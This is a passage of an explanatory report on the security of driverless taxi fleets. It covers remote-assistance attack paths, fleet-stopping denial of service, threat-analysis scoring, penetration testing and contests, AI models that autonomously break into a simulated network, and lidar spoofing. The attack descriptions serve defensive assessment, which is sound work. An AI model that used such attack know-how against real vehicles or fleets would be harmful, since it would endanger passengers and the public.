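But someone may be able to drive a car remotely even if its maker left that feature out. The Jeep wasn't designed for remote control, yet Miller and Valasek reached its brakes. That makes it doubtful to infer, as Interiano does explicitly for Aurora, that no outsider can control a truck remotely because it is designed not to allow remote control of steering or braking. Whether someone could do something similar to a Waymo depends on its gateways, signatures and keys, and we can learn little about those from the tools that Waymo gives its agents.

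SecureWorld pointed out that Peña's reply also doesn't rule out an attack on the guidance itself. Someone who broke into the backend might send false answers that appear to come from the agents. Waymo encrypts the link between the car and the servers, and each verifies the other's identity. This stops an outsider who gets between them, but not an intruder who already controls the servers, because the servers' own keys would authenticate the intruder's messages.

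An attacker could also change what the agent sees instead of changing the agent's answers. If an old or altered image shows a clear road when the road is not clear, the agent will give a wrong answer in good faith. The attacker might alter the image on the network or fool the car's sensors from the roadside. Zoox says that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can check guidance only against data from its sensors, so fooling them could mislead both the car and the agent.

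An insider can do harm without breaking in. If an agent takes a bribe to give wrong answers, those answers will still arrive encrypted and intact, just as Alice's code confirmed a speed limit she had misread. The way Waymo assigns requests limits the damage. With 70 agents on duty, one dishonest agent would receive about one request in 70 and could not choose the car. Tesla likewise says its operators connect to a car only when its software assigns them to it. Someone who took over the assignment software would not face that limit.

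At the hearing, Peña could not say how many agents were overseas. Two weeks later, Waymo told Markey that about half worked in two Philippine cities, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Each agent's permissions probably matter more for security than the country they work in, but the extra sites and contractors give an attacker more people to bribe or deceive.

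Waymo also told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its remote assistance in 2025, including its cybersecurity. The auditors spent several days at one centre and checked training and procedures. That is useful evidence about how the staff work, but Waymo does not mention the auditors trying to hack into the system.

### Which companies allow remote driving?

In their replies to Markey, Zoox, Waymo and Tesla draw the line in different places:

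| | Can a person drive the car remotely? | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | No | Assess the scene or suggest a path. The car decides whether and how to follow it. |
| Waymo | No, apart from one tool that it has used only in training | Answer questions and suggest paths. The unused tool moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems, or drive it at up to 10 mph. |

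Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also rule out remote driving. Waymo contrasts itself with other American and Chinese companies, saying it has never used remote driving because this is far more sensitive to delay.

Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. That is an advantage when a stopped car is blocking an ambulance. Tesla's operators can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and only after the system has checked the connection and the health of the car. They have to log in with a hardware key or similar device, and the link is encrypted.

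The speed limit reduces the harm an intruder could do. At 10 mph a car has one ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and it travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. But a car at 10 mph can still knock down a pedestrian or block a junction, and an intruder may be able to override a limit set in software. Tesla gave Markey no figure for the delay on its link, although delay matters more for remote driving than for advice.

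### When stopping is the attack

A driverless car that loses its connection is generally designed to make a minimal-risk stop. Nuro's cars come to a safe state if they lose the connection completely, and Motional's do so if it fails during a remote session. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. For a single car, stopping in this way is a sensible response whether the cause is a broken aerial or an attacker.

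The same rule gives an attacker a way to stop many cars in a fleet at once. Someone who can overwhelm the company's servers may not need to forge a command or learn a key, because the cars are designed to stop when they lose contact. A hundred cars stopped in traffic lanes could close a district, though they would only be a nuisance if they parked along the kerb.

In San Francisco, Riley Walz, whom Hong calls a "tech prankster", organised 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars backed up to a standstill, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Hong describes this as a denial-of-service attack, or flooding a service with more requests than it can handle. Stronger encryption would have made no difference because nobody broke into the cars or the servers, but a limit on how many cars the backend sends to one street would have helped.

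Ordinary events have had similar effects. After the 4 July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record, an incident registry. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that the cars blocked traffic for hours.

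On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in the same city, and several Waymos could not get through and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets. Waymo paused its service in the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

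Neither stoppage involved an attacker, but both would have looked much the same as an attack to someone stuck behind the cars. An attacker might also try to imitate or wait for the conditions that stopped the cars.

A shortage of agents could also hold up a fleet. SFist (2026) gives San Francisco's mass power cut of December 2025 as an example of the unpredictable situations in which agents provide input. When traffic lights go dark across a city, many cars may send questions at the same moment. If 1,000 cars did so, and each of 70 agents took 30 seconds per question, the last car would get its answer after:

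1,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 430 seconds, or about 7 minutes

That is a long time for a car to wait at a junction. An attacker who could make cars send unnecessary questions would create the same queue, even if every agent answered correctly.

### How many stopped cars freeze a city?

Skanda Vivek, a physicist, and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology modeled what would happen if hackers disabled many connected cars at once. Ornes (2020) describes the model in *How to hack a self-driving car*. It treats cars as particles that obey equations of motion, and each car changes lanes if this brings it closer to its programmed speed. The researchers first checked that their simulated traffic on a three-lane road matched patterns on real roads, then made a random share of the cars stop.

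Researchers found that if 10% to 20% of cars stopped during rush hour, half of Manhattan would come to a standstill. In later simulations, disabling 5% of the cars was enough to gridlock a five-by-five grid within 15 minutes. Fire engines and ambulances would be stuck too.

The blockage is sudden because of geometry. On a three-lane road, traffic can get round one stopped car, or two side by side, but not three. As a simplified example, divide a kilometre of road into 150 rows of three spaces, and let cars fill half of the spaces. If 10% of the cars stop, each space has a 5% chance of holding a stopped car, and the chance that a whole row is blocked is:

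0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

Doubling the share of stopped cars to 20% raises the chance that a given row is blocked eightfold, to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. On a ten-kilometre trip, which has 1,500 rows, a driver's chance of meeting a blocked row rises from 17% to 78%.

Vivek's percentages are shares of all the cars on the road, so current driverless fleets are probably too small to stop traffic across a large city. If 50,000 cars are moving through a city at rush hour, 10% is 5,000. The June recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymos, and those were spread over several cities. A smaller number could still block a neighbourhood where they gather, as the 50 cars blocked one street. For now, ordinary connected cars are a bigger worry on this measure because there are many more of them.

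A real attack might need more or fewer cars than the model predicts. In the model, cars stop where they are, but many driverless cars would try to pull over first. The model also picks the cars at random, but an attacker might choose the ones on bridges and at busy junctions, and would then need fewer.

Vivek proposes connecting cars to many small local networks instead of one large one, so that a break-in reaches only some of the cars. This works best if the networks don't share a weakness. If they all run the same login software, an attacker may be able to repeat the break-in on each one, much as Shah and Curry used one discovery against two carmakers.

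### One owner for the whole fleet

No confirmed intrusion into a driverless taxi fleet appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. A lack of known intrusions is weak evidence that any system is secure, especially when the fleets are still small and new. A better argument in their favour is that professional owners can respond faster than private ones.

The clearest advantage of driverless taxis is that they are easier to repair. Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the school-bus recall, whereas many Jeep owners put off installing their update. A driverless taxi also returns regularly to a company depot, where mechanics can replace a part that an over-the-air update can't fix.

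A company can also keep watch over its cars. May Mobility uses a security centre that continuously monitors messages between its vehicles and its remote assistance system, and Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car. Few private owners could do the same, and the Kia owners received no warning.

When a problem appears, the company can take the cars off the road. Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm and then paused the service. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a million private cars could only ask their owners to stop driving.

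Fixing software flaws quickly may become more valuable. Louay Abdelkader of QNX told Hong that AI has greatly shortened the time hackers need to find and exploit flaws. QNX sells software to carmakers, so he has an interest in the warning. If he is right, a fleet that can install a fix overnight has a growing advantage over cars that wait months for a dealer visit.

A quick repair helps only if the company has noticed the problem and the repair works. NHTSA is still investigating the repair for how the cars behave around school buses. An intruder who left few traces could go unnoticed for a long time.

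The power to update or halt every car is also what an intruder would most want. Someone who controlled the backend might use it against the fleet while locking out the company's staff. Sending each update to a small group of cars first would limit the damage, as would requiring a second person to approve any command that affects the whole fleet. The company also needs a way to withdraw its cars that doesn't depend on the servers under attack. Ideally the cars would drive to a depot or pull off the road a few at a time, because if the company stopped them all where they were, it would cause the traffic jam that the attacker wanted.

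## How is a car tested for security?

Manufacturers begin with a threat analysis, in which engineers list what an attacker could do and how hard each attack would be. They then review the software, feed it malformed data, and pay people to try to break in. None of these methods can show that a car has no flaws left. If testers find no flaws, how much that means depends on who they were, how long they had and what they had access to.

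NMFTA's *Response to FMCSA Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2026), from a US trucking association, puts threat modelling in the design stage, followed by secure coding and then adversarial testing before the product is final.

### Threat analysis

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) is the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Its threat analysis resembles hazard analysis, but engineers rate how hard an attack would be instead of how often a dangerous situation comes up.

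The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied the standard to driverless trucks that follow waypoints suggested remotely by a person. Its *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports more than 90 threat scenarios for the link between the person and the truck, and 24 possible protective measures. The example below works through one scenario for a driverless taxi. Its ratings are invented unless a source is named.

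The engineers start with an asset and the property that needs protecting. Here the asset is a remote agent's answer to a question from the car, and the property is the answer's integrity. They then describe the damage a forged answer could cause. For example, the car could drive past a stopped school bus, as one did in Austin because of an agent's mistake, and hit a child. The threat scenario is the cause of that damage, in this case someone forging the answer "No".

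The standard has four categories of impact (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each with four levels from negligible to severe. A child's death is a severe safety impact, even though its privacy impact is negligible.

Next, the engineers consider the attack paths, the series of steps that would get a forged answer to the car. They give each path points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires, so a harder attack gets more points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the standard's example scale, on which a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

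| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the answer between the servers and the car | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Bribe a remote agent | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Break into the backend | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | Very low |

The first row uses real points from *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests*, a study of a driverless city shuttle. They apply to an attacker who alters data in transit from the servers to the vehicle.

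For the second row, suppose the company has 70 agents on duty and its cars together send them ten questions a day about school buses. A bribed agent would get one of these questions about once a week, which adds 1 point for time. The agent can't choose the car or the place, so the opportunity is rated "difficult", which adds 10 points. Breaking into the backend takes an expert (6 points) up to six months (17 points).

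The engineers then combine feasibility with impact to rate the risk. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's example matrix. For a severe impact, the risk is 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if it is low, 4 if it is medium and 5 if it is high. When several paths lead to the same damage, the standard suggests using the easiest one, so the risk here is 5, the maximum.

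The company can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it, share it with another company, or accept it. Suppose the company adds a keyed code to every answer, like Alice and Bob's. This blocks the first path, but the risk falls only to 4 because a bribed agent's answer would still carry a valid code.

So the company also requires two agents to answer "No" before a car may pass a bus. An attacker who bribes two of the 70 has to wait until both happen to get the same question:

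2/70 × 1/69 = 1 in 2,415

At ten questions a day, that takes about 240 days on average. Anything over six months scores 19 points for time, which raises the total for bribery from 14 to 32. Both remaining paths now have very low feasibility, and the risk is 2, the lowest value in the matrix for a severe impact. If the company accepts the remaining risk based on certain assumptions, it has to record them and may need to check later whether they still hold.

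Testers can check each protective measure on a closed track with a dummy school bus. They can send the car answers with no code, a wrong code, and a genuine code copied from an earlier answer. They can then have one agent say "No" while the other says "Yes" or nothing. The car fails if it moves in any of these cases.

This method is limited because engineers can rate only the paths they think of. The table leaves out an attacker who shows the agents an old picture of an empty street. Two honest agents would both answer "No", and the car would pass every test above but still drive past the bus. *Defining the appropriate TARA scope*, from a Packt engineering handbook, also warns that teams tend to consider only cars in use and forget production, maintenance and scrapping. They might not ask, for example, what happens to the keys in a taxi that the company sells for parts.

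The ratings also depend heavily on the method engineers use. The standard only gives examples of methods for rating feasibility, and Breier and Hou show that these give different results. The simplest method is based only on where the attacker is, and rates the feasibility of any attack over a network as high. Breaking into the backend has a risk of 5 under this method, but a risk of 2 based on its 27 points.

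Under the points system, one of the hardware attacks that Breier and Hou examined could get any of the four ratings. The attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at a chip to make it skip a check on new software. The rating depends partly on how long this takes. The first person to do it may need months, but once someone has published the method, others can follow it quickly. The rating also depends on whether the attacker owns the car or has to reach someone else's car unnoticed.

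Marques and colleagues found a smaller difference when they used another method to rate an example from the standard itself, a forged signal that switches off a car's headlamps at night. They got a risk of 3 instead of 4. The numbers are useful for deciding what to work on first, but differences like these mean they are not measurements of how likely an attack is.

### Code review

Code reviewers get the program's source code and usually its design documents. They read the most sensitive parts themselves and use static analysis tools to scan the rest. A finding is a passage that breaks a rule of safe programming, even if nobody has shown that an attacker could use it. In the 2011 experiments, for example, the telematics unit copied a message into memory without checking that it would fit. A reviewer could have spotted the missing check from the code alone.

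Simple mistakes are worth looking for. Wang and colleagues concluded from the 649 flaws they studied that the industry's main problem is neglect of basic precautions, more than an inability to stop advanced attacks. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* attributes the 2026 attacks on two carmakers to a lack of "101-level best practices", including passwords written into code. An automatic scan can often find such passwords.

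Code review can't find mistakes that lie outside the code being reviewed. The default password on the login servers was a setting, and the filter meant to protect them was a separate program that read web addresses differently from the servers. Someone who reviewed either program alone might have found nothing wrong. Manufacturers also buy much of their software from suppliers, who may not hand over the source code. Wang and colleagues found some publicly known flaws in cars even though fixes had existed since 2017. To catch such flaws, a company needs to list every component and its version, then compare the list with published flaws.

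Sometimes the flaw is in the standard that the programmers followed, so a reviewer who compares the program with that standard could miss it. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in new standards for communication between a car's computers. The core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

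### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, a computer sends huge numbers of malformed inputs to a running program or control unit. The tester needs a way to send these inputs and a way to tell when something goes wrong. An input counts as a finding if it reliably makes the target crash, freeze or do something it shouldn't. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes how testers can use attack paths from the threat analysis to choose which connections to fuzz.

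Random inputs alone are not very effective. Suppose that a control unit crashes on just one of the 1.1 trillion possible strings of five bytes. At 1,000 a second, trying them all would take:

1,100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.1 billion seconds, or about 35 years

Many fuzzers therefore track which parts of the program each input reaches, and build on any input that reaches a new part. If the program checks the five bytes one after another, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, keep it and move on to the second. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the fuzzer needs at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 attempts, which take just over a second. But the tester must be able to see inside the program while it runs, and an outsider with a sealed control unit often can't.

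Fuzzing is poor at finding flaws that don't look like malfunctions. For example, a backend can unlock a car for a stranger without crashing. Such authorisation errors are common, which may be one reason why people used fuzzing to find only 15 of the 649 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied. Eight of those 15 could make a system stop working.

Message authentication can also make a fuzzing result look better than it is. If a control unit rejects every message without a valid authentication code, even a million malformed messages without one will test only that check. To test the software behind it, the tester needs the key used to generate valid codes. An attacker who had taken over the telematics unit might have that key too.

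### Penetration tests and red teams

Penetration testers get permission, a deadline and a list of systems they may attack. They get no documentation in a "black-box" test, while in a "white-box" test they get the designs and often the source code, so they spend less time working out how the system is built. A finding is a working attack, described in enough detail for the company to repeat it. According to *SaSeVAL*, the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 recommended penetration tests for validating security and also discussed using them to look for flaws during development.

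That list of systems often determines what they miss. In the shuttle study, the researchers ran four penetration tests. They sent the vehicle false satellite-positioning signals, jammed the real ones, set up a fake mobile antenna, and tried to force the connection down to an older, weaker type of mobile network. All four were radio attacks. None involved trying to break into the servers, although the researchers had given a risk of 4 to someone impersonating the backend to send the shuttle arbitrary data. Testing only the vehicle becomes a more serious omission as reported flaws shift towards apps and cloud services.

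Testers can also spend their time on the wrong part of a device. Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on car components. Seven used a feature built in for engineers or mechanics, such as a debugging connection or an update mechanism, and only four included an attack on the encryption. Breier and Hou also cite successful attacks on processors certified to ASIL D, the strictest safety level, even though these processors run each calculation twice and compare the results. The equipment for the simplest such attacks costs tens of dollars.

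Hardware attacks matter even to someone worried only about remote hacking. If every car in a fleet holds the same key, an attacker can buy one control unit from a scrapyard, extract the key and then use it over the network.

A red team gets a goal, such as sending a stop command to one particular empty car in the depot, instead of a list of things to test. The team may trick employees into giving up passwords or walk into the depot in a borrowed uniform, within limits agreed with a few managers. Nobody else at the company knows about the exercise, so it also tests whether the staff notice. The findings include the route the team took and how long it went undetected.

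At the Austin dealership, the former employee allegedly logged in with a colleague's password. The website may have worked as its programmers intended, so code review and fuzzing could have found nothing wrong. A red team would probably have tried stolen passwords early. But a red team needs only one way in, so it may leave many others untested. It also can't try the most dangerous attacks on a fleet that is carrying passengers.

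### Competitions

Contests bring in many testers at once. Wang and colleagues organised eight contests in China between January 2023 and April 2024. Each lasted about 15 days and involved six vehicle models, some supplied by manufacturers and the rest rented at an average of $71 a day. About 95% of the contestants had competed in security contests before.

Each team got a car and its app, with normal access to both but no documentation. After the testing phase, the team had to repeat its attack on a second car of the same model without any legitimate access. The second test showed whether a stranger could carry out the attack, because one that depends on being logged in as the owner would fail.

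The contests produced 751 reports, and researchers sent in another 139 through a website that was open all year. The organisers reproduced the attacks on real vehicles, removed duplicates and rejected anything out of scope, which reduced the 890 reports to 649 flaws:

| | Reports | Confirmed flaws | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 751 | 592 | 79% |
| Sent in through the website | 139 | 57 | 41% |
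| Total | 890 | 649 | 73% |

Bounties came to more than $340,000, or about $520 per confirmed flaw. Running the contests, checking the reports and analysing the flaws also took 98 person-months, or about three working days per flaw.

The organisers rated 55% of the flaws as low risk and 34% as medium. They rated nine as critical, mainly because each affected every car of a particular brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Only about ten could have led to a driving accident. Wang and colleagues caution that a two-week competition is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. The contestants also reported no flaws in sensors.

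Prizes are higher at Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest in Tokyo. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants earned $1,047,000 over three days in January for 76 previously unreported flaws. The year before, they earned $886,250 for 49, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*. The average prize per flaw fell from about $18,100 to $13,800. The number of flaws found depends partly on who enters and what the organisers let them attack, so the increase doesn't mean that products got worse.

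On the last day of the 2026 contest, contestants broke into only entertainment units and chargers for electric cars. One team installed a playable version of the video game *Doom* on a charger. These results show that such products have flaws, but they are not direct evidence about the security of a driverless car's brakes.

### What a clean result means

Suppose that a car has one serious flaw and each tester has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that ten testers who work independently all miss it is:

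0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

It would take 21 testers to reduce the chance that they all miss a given flaw to 1%. Most cars have more than one flaw. If a car has 12, the average in the Chinese contests, and each is equally hard to find, ten testers will miss 1.3 of them on average. They have only a 26% chance of finding all 12, and an attacker may need only one that they missed.

The calculation is too optimistic, because testers don't work independently. They take the same courses, use the same tools and read about the same famous attacks. Suppose that half of all flaws are of a familiar kind, which each tester has a 40% chance of finding, and the other half are of a kind that none of them ever looks for. The average chance is still 20%, but the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is now:

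½ × 0.6¹⁰ + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.503, or about 50%

Adding more testers with the same background barely helps, since the figure can never fall below 50%. Hiring someone with a different background, such as a web specialist for a team of hardware experts, would help more.

The overlap between testers gives some idea of how much they have missed. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists, then the second team found a quarter of what the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there must be about 60:

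20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two teams found 30 different flaws between them. Based on the overlap in their findings, about 30 more remain. This estimate is too low if the teams looked in the same places, because they would then find more of the same flaws and miss the same others.

Contestants at Pwn2Own often used a flaw that was already known or that another researcher had found. The organisers call this a "collision", according to VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3*. Seven of the 13 successful entries that Childs lists for the last day involved at least one collision. This could mean that the products had few flaws left, or that the teams had all tried the same things.

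The contest also shows that one failed attack is weak evidence that a device is secure. Childs reports that on the first day, a team failed to break into a Kenwood entertainment unit, the DNR1007XR. On the third day, another team broke into the same model through a flaw that no one else had used.

A clean result therefore means only that a particular search found no problems. Readers learn something about that search from "Four testers with the source code spent six weeks on the June software and its backend", but very little from "independent experts tested our cars and found no problems". Even the first statement no longer fully applies once the company changes the software.

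### Who may test a driverless taxi?

Many companies have a standing bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. They usually get no help beyond a list of what they may test, and what they find depends partly on what the company pays for. Waymo takes part in the programme run by Google and its parent company, Alphabet, but says on its website that the programme does not cover research on its vehicles or driving system. Riders who tamper with a car or try to get round its security controls may lose their accounts or face legal action.

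There is a good case for such limits. Waymo's cars drive on public roads, often with passengers. Someone who sends odd messages to a moving car to see what happens could make it brake in front of a truck, and the people at risk have not agreed to the experiment. A rider who tampers with a car may leave it in a worse state for the next passenger. Testing the servers that support the cars could disrupt many cars at once. And if hundreds of hobbyists were probing the fleet, staff would find it harder to spot real attackers.

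But attackers ignore the rules, so the limits mainly keep out people who would have reported what they found. Miller and Valasek could get a Jeep and take it apart, but dealers don't sell Waymos, so outsiders have few lawful ways to examine one. The company depends on its own staff and the testers it hires, who may share blind spots. Someone who finds a flaw by accident has no promise of a reward and some reason to fear a lawsuit, so they may say nothing.

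The safety argument against outside testing is strong for cars in service but much weaker for a parked car at a closed site. In the Chinese contests, the manufacturers gave permission, the contestants signed confidentiality agreements, and the organisers told the manufacturers about every confirmed flaw before publishing anything. A driverless taxi company could do the same with a few retired cars and a copy of its servers that is not connected to the real fleet. Waymo may already let outside testers do this under private contracts, since the exclusion applies only to the public programme, but the public can't tell how thorough any such tests are.

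### How AI changes the cost

Searching for flaws used to require scarce experts, which limited both attackers and testers. AI models can now do some of this work cheaply. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Earlier, in April 2026, a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

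The designers of the Zero Energy network did not plant a way in, and they put the network through threat modelling and a security design review, according to AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Manufacturers start with the same methods, which left at least one route into this network open.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At $200 an hour, $50 pays for 15 minutes of a human expert's time. However, the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

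The test targeted a company network rather than a car, so it involved no CAN bus, telematics unit or control units with unusual chips. A tester can copy a simulated network a hundred times and attack all the copies at once, but to attack a real control unit, they have to get one, connect to it and wait for it to restart after each crash. The result is more relevant to the backend, which is a set of company servers, than to the car itself.

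If the result did carry over to a backend, it would change the threat analysis of the forged answer. Breaking into the backend had 27 points, including 17 for up to six months of work and 6 for an expert. With an AI model, the time might fall to less than a day (0 points), and a merely proficient person (3 points) could run it:

0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7

The attack's feasibility rises from very low to high and its risk from 2 to 5, without any change to the car or its servers. Even if the attack took a month, the total would be only 11, which is still high feasibility. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) recommends updating the analysis throughout a vehicle's life because threats evolve, and a car stays on the road for many years.

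Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is a little more reassuring. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. Zero Energy had stronger controls than the institute's earlier network, but may not have been as well protected as Irregular's hardest targets. In response to the institute's result, Britain's cybersecurity agency said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

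Manufacturers can use the same tools, with some advantages over attackers. They own much of the source code, can give the AI model valid keys, and can run it on every new version before release. A hundred runs at $50 each would cost $5,000. But runs of the same model would probably miss most of the same flaws, and an attacker using a different model might find them.

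## Which test would catch which weakness?

No single test would catch every kind of weakness described so far. Tests of how a car drives and how it copes with broken parts miss flaws in the company's servers, and penetration tests miss driving mistakes such as passing a stopped school bus. The hardest weakness to test for is sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a car's sensors false signals or shows them misleading objects.

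The table below rates eight tests against six weaknesses. Two of the tests have not appeared earlier in this report. In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose, for example by cutting the power to a control unit, and check whether the car responds safely. In a fleet-level exercise, a company's staff practice responding to an event that affects many cars at once.

"Likely" means that a competent team using the test in the usual way would probably find the weakness. A dagger (†) marks a rating supported by a documented case or a study. The other ratings are judgements.

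| Weakness | Road miles | Scenario simulation | Fault injection | Hazard analysis | Threat analysis | Penetration test of the car | Penetration test of the backend | Fleet-level exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random brake-controller fault | Possible: only if it is frequent | Unlikely: simulated brakes normally work | Likely: engineers cause the fault themselves | Likely: brake failure is an obvious hazard | Unlikely: there is no attacker | Unlikely: testers seek a way in | Unlikely: the fault is in the car | Unlikely: it affects one car at a time |
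| School-bus error | Possible†: people saw it, but crash counts missed it | Likely: many bus stops are cheap to stage | Unlikely: no part had failed | Possible: covers the situation, not the bug | Unlikely: there was no attacker | Unlikely: nobody broke in | Unlikely: the error was in the driving software | Unlikely: each car erred alone |
| Jeep's open path to the CAN bus | Unlikely†: normal use did not reveal it | Unlikely: most simulators leave out the wiring | Possible: false messages would work, but the way in stays hidden | Unlikely: assumes honest senders | Likely: engineers trace paths to the brakes | Likely†: researchers found it this way | Unlikely: the path bypassed the company's servers | Unlikely: rehearses the response only |
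| 2026 login-server flaw | Unlikely: the cars drove normally | Unlikely: there are no login servers in it | Unlikely: no part had failed | Unlikely: the flaw was outside the car | Possible: covers the server, not its password | Unlikely: the flaw was outside the car | Likely†: researchers found it this way | Possible: if a red team starts it |
| Mass-booking pile-up | Possible†: crowds and storms caused similar jams | Possible: only with the whole fleet in it | Unlikely: no part had failed | Unlikely: each car worked as designed | Possible: if it covers misuse by customers | Unlikely: nobody attacked a car | Possible: if the rules allow flooding | Likely: staff can stage the same event |
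| Sensor spoofing | Unlikely: ordinary traffic has few attackers | Possible†: shows the reaction, not whether the signal gets in | Possible: corrupted data, but not chosen by an opponent | Possible: covers misreadings, not chosen ones | Possible: covers the attack, not its success rate | Possible†: if testers attack the sensors | Unlikely: the signal bypasses the servers | Unlikely: each car needs an attacker nearby |

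Road miles are a poor way to find a rare brake fault. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles took about 11 million hours. In that time, a brake controller that meets the ASIL D target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours would probably not have failed, and one ten times worse would have failed about once. Even with that many miles, we could barely distinguish the two. An engineer can cause the failure in an afternoon with fault injection, but this shows only how the car responds. The failure rate still has to come from the hazard analysis and the data on the parts.

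Simulation is well suited to catching the school-bus error. If a car sets off too early at 1% of buses, 300 simulated stops give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The simulation has to continue after the car stops, because Waymo's cars often stopped at first and then set off too early. The simulated bus also has to behave like a real one, because a team that models its lights or stop arm wrongly might see no errors.

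A threat analysis of the Jeep would have led an engineer to ask what separated the mobile network from the brakes. A hazard analysis would probably have missed the open path between them, although ordinary safety checks on speed did limit the damage.

The login-server flaw shows why the car and the backend need separate penetration tests. In the Chinese contests, Wang, Ning and colleagues recorded 26 flaws of the kinds that affect websites, and all of them were in cloud platforms. Hardware experts examining only the car would have had little chance of finding them.

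A simulator that tests one driverless car in ordinary traffic would miss the booking prank, because the problem came from the system that sent 50 cars to one street. Backend testers could find this weakness by flooding the booking service with requests, but companies often forbid that on a live system. In a fleet-level exercise, staff could send the same 50 bookings to a copy of the system and check whether anything limits them.

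### Sensor spoofing

Spoofing is a security problem because it is deliberate, but the attacker doesn't have to break into a computer. Signatures and keyed codes don't help, because the false data comes from the car's own camera or lidar.

Attacks often exploit a weakness that safety engineers already look for, such as software misreading an image. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a car using driver assistance hit an overturned truck. The cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the image. JRC researchers also put a sticker on a stop sign, and sign-recognition software read the sign as "end of speed limit". Nobody chose the truck's colour to fool a camera, but an attacker can try thousands of stickers on a computer and print the best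 one. A test with 1,000 dirty or faded signs therefore gives a good estimate of how often the software misreads such signs, but little evidence of whether it would misread a sign with that sticker.

The best road evidence on lidar comes from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They put a laser device beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it, and drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards the pedestrian and the device at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), four times at each. The device located the lidar by the lidar's laser light from about 110 metres away, tracked it and drowned out its measurements. At every speed, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not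 counting reaction time.

The 96% applies to single measurements, not whole drives. If the lidar scans ten times a second, a car at 60 km/h makes six scans as it goes from 30 metres away to 20. If each scan has an independent 96% chance of missing the pedestrian, the chance that all six miss is:

0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78

A car that brakes at a single sighting would therefore have some chance of stopping, while one that waits for several sightings would have almost none. Waiting prevents needless braking for stray reflections in normal traffic, but it also makes this attack easier.

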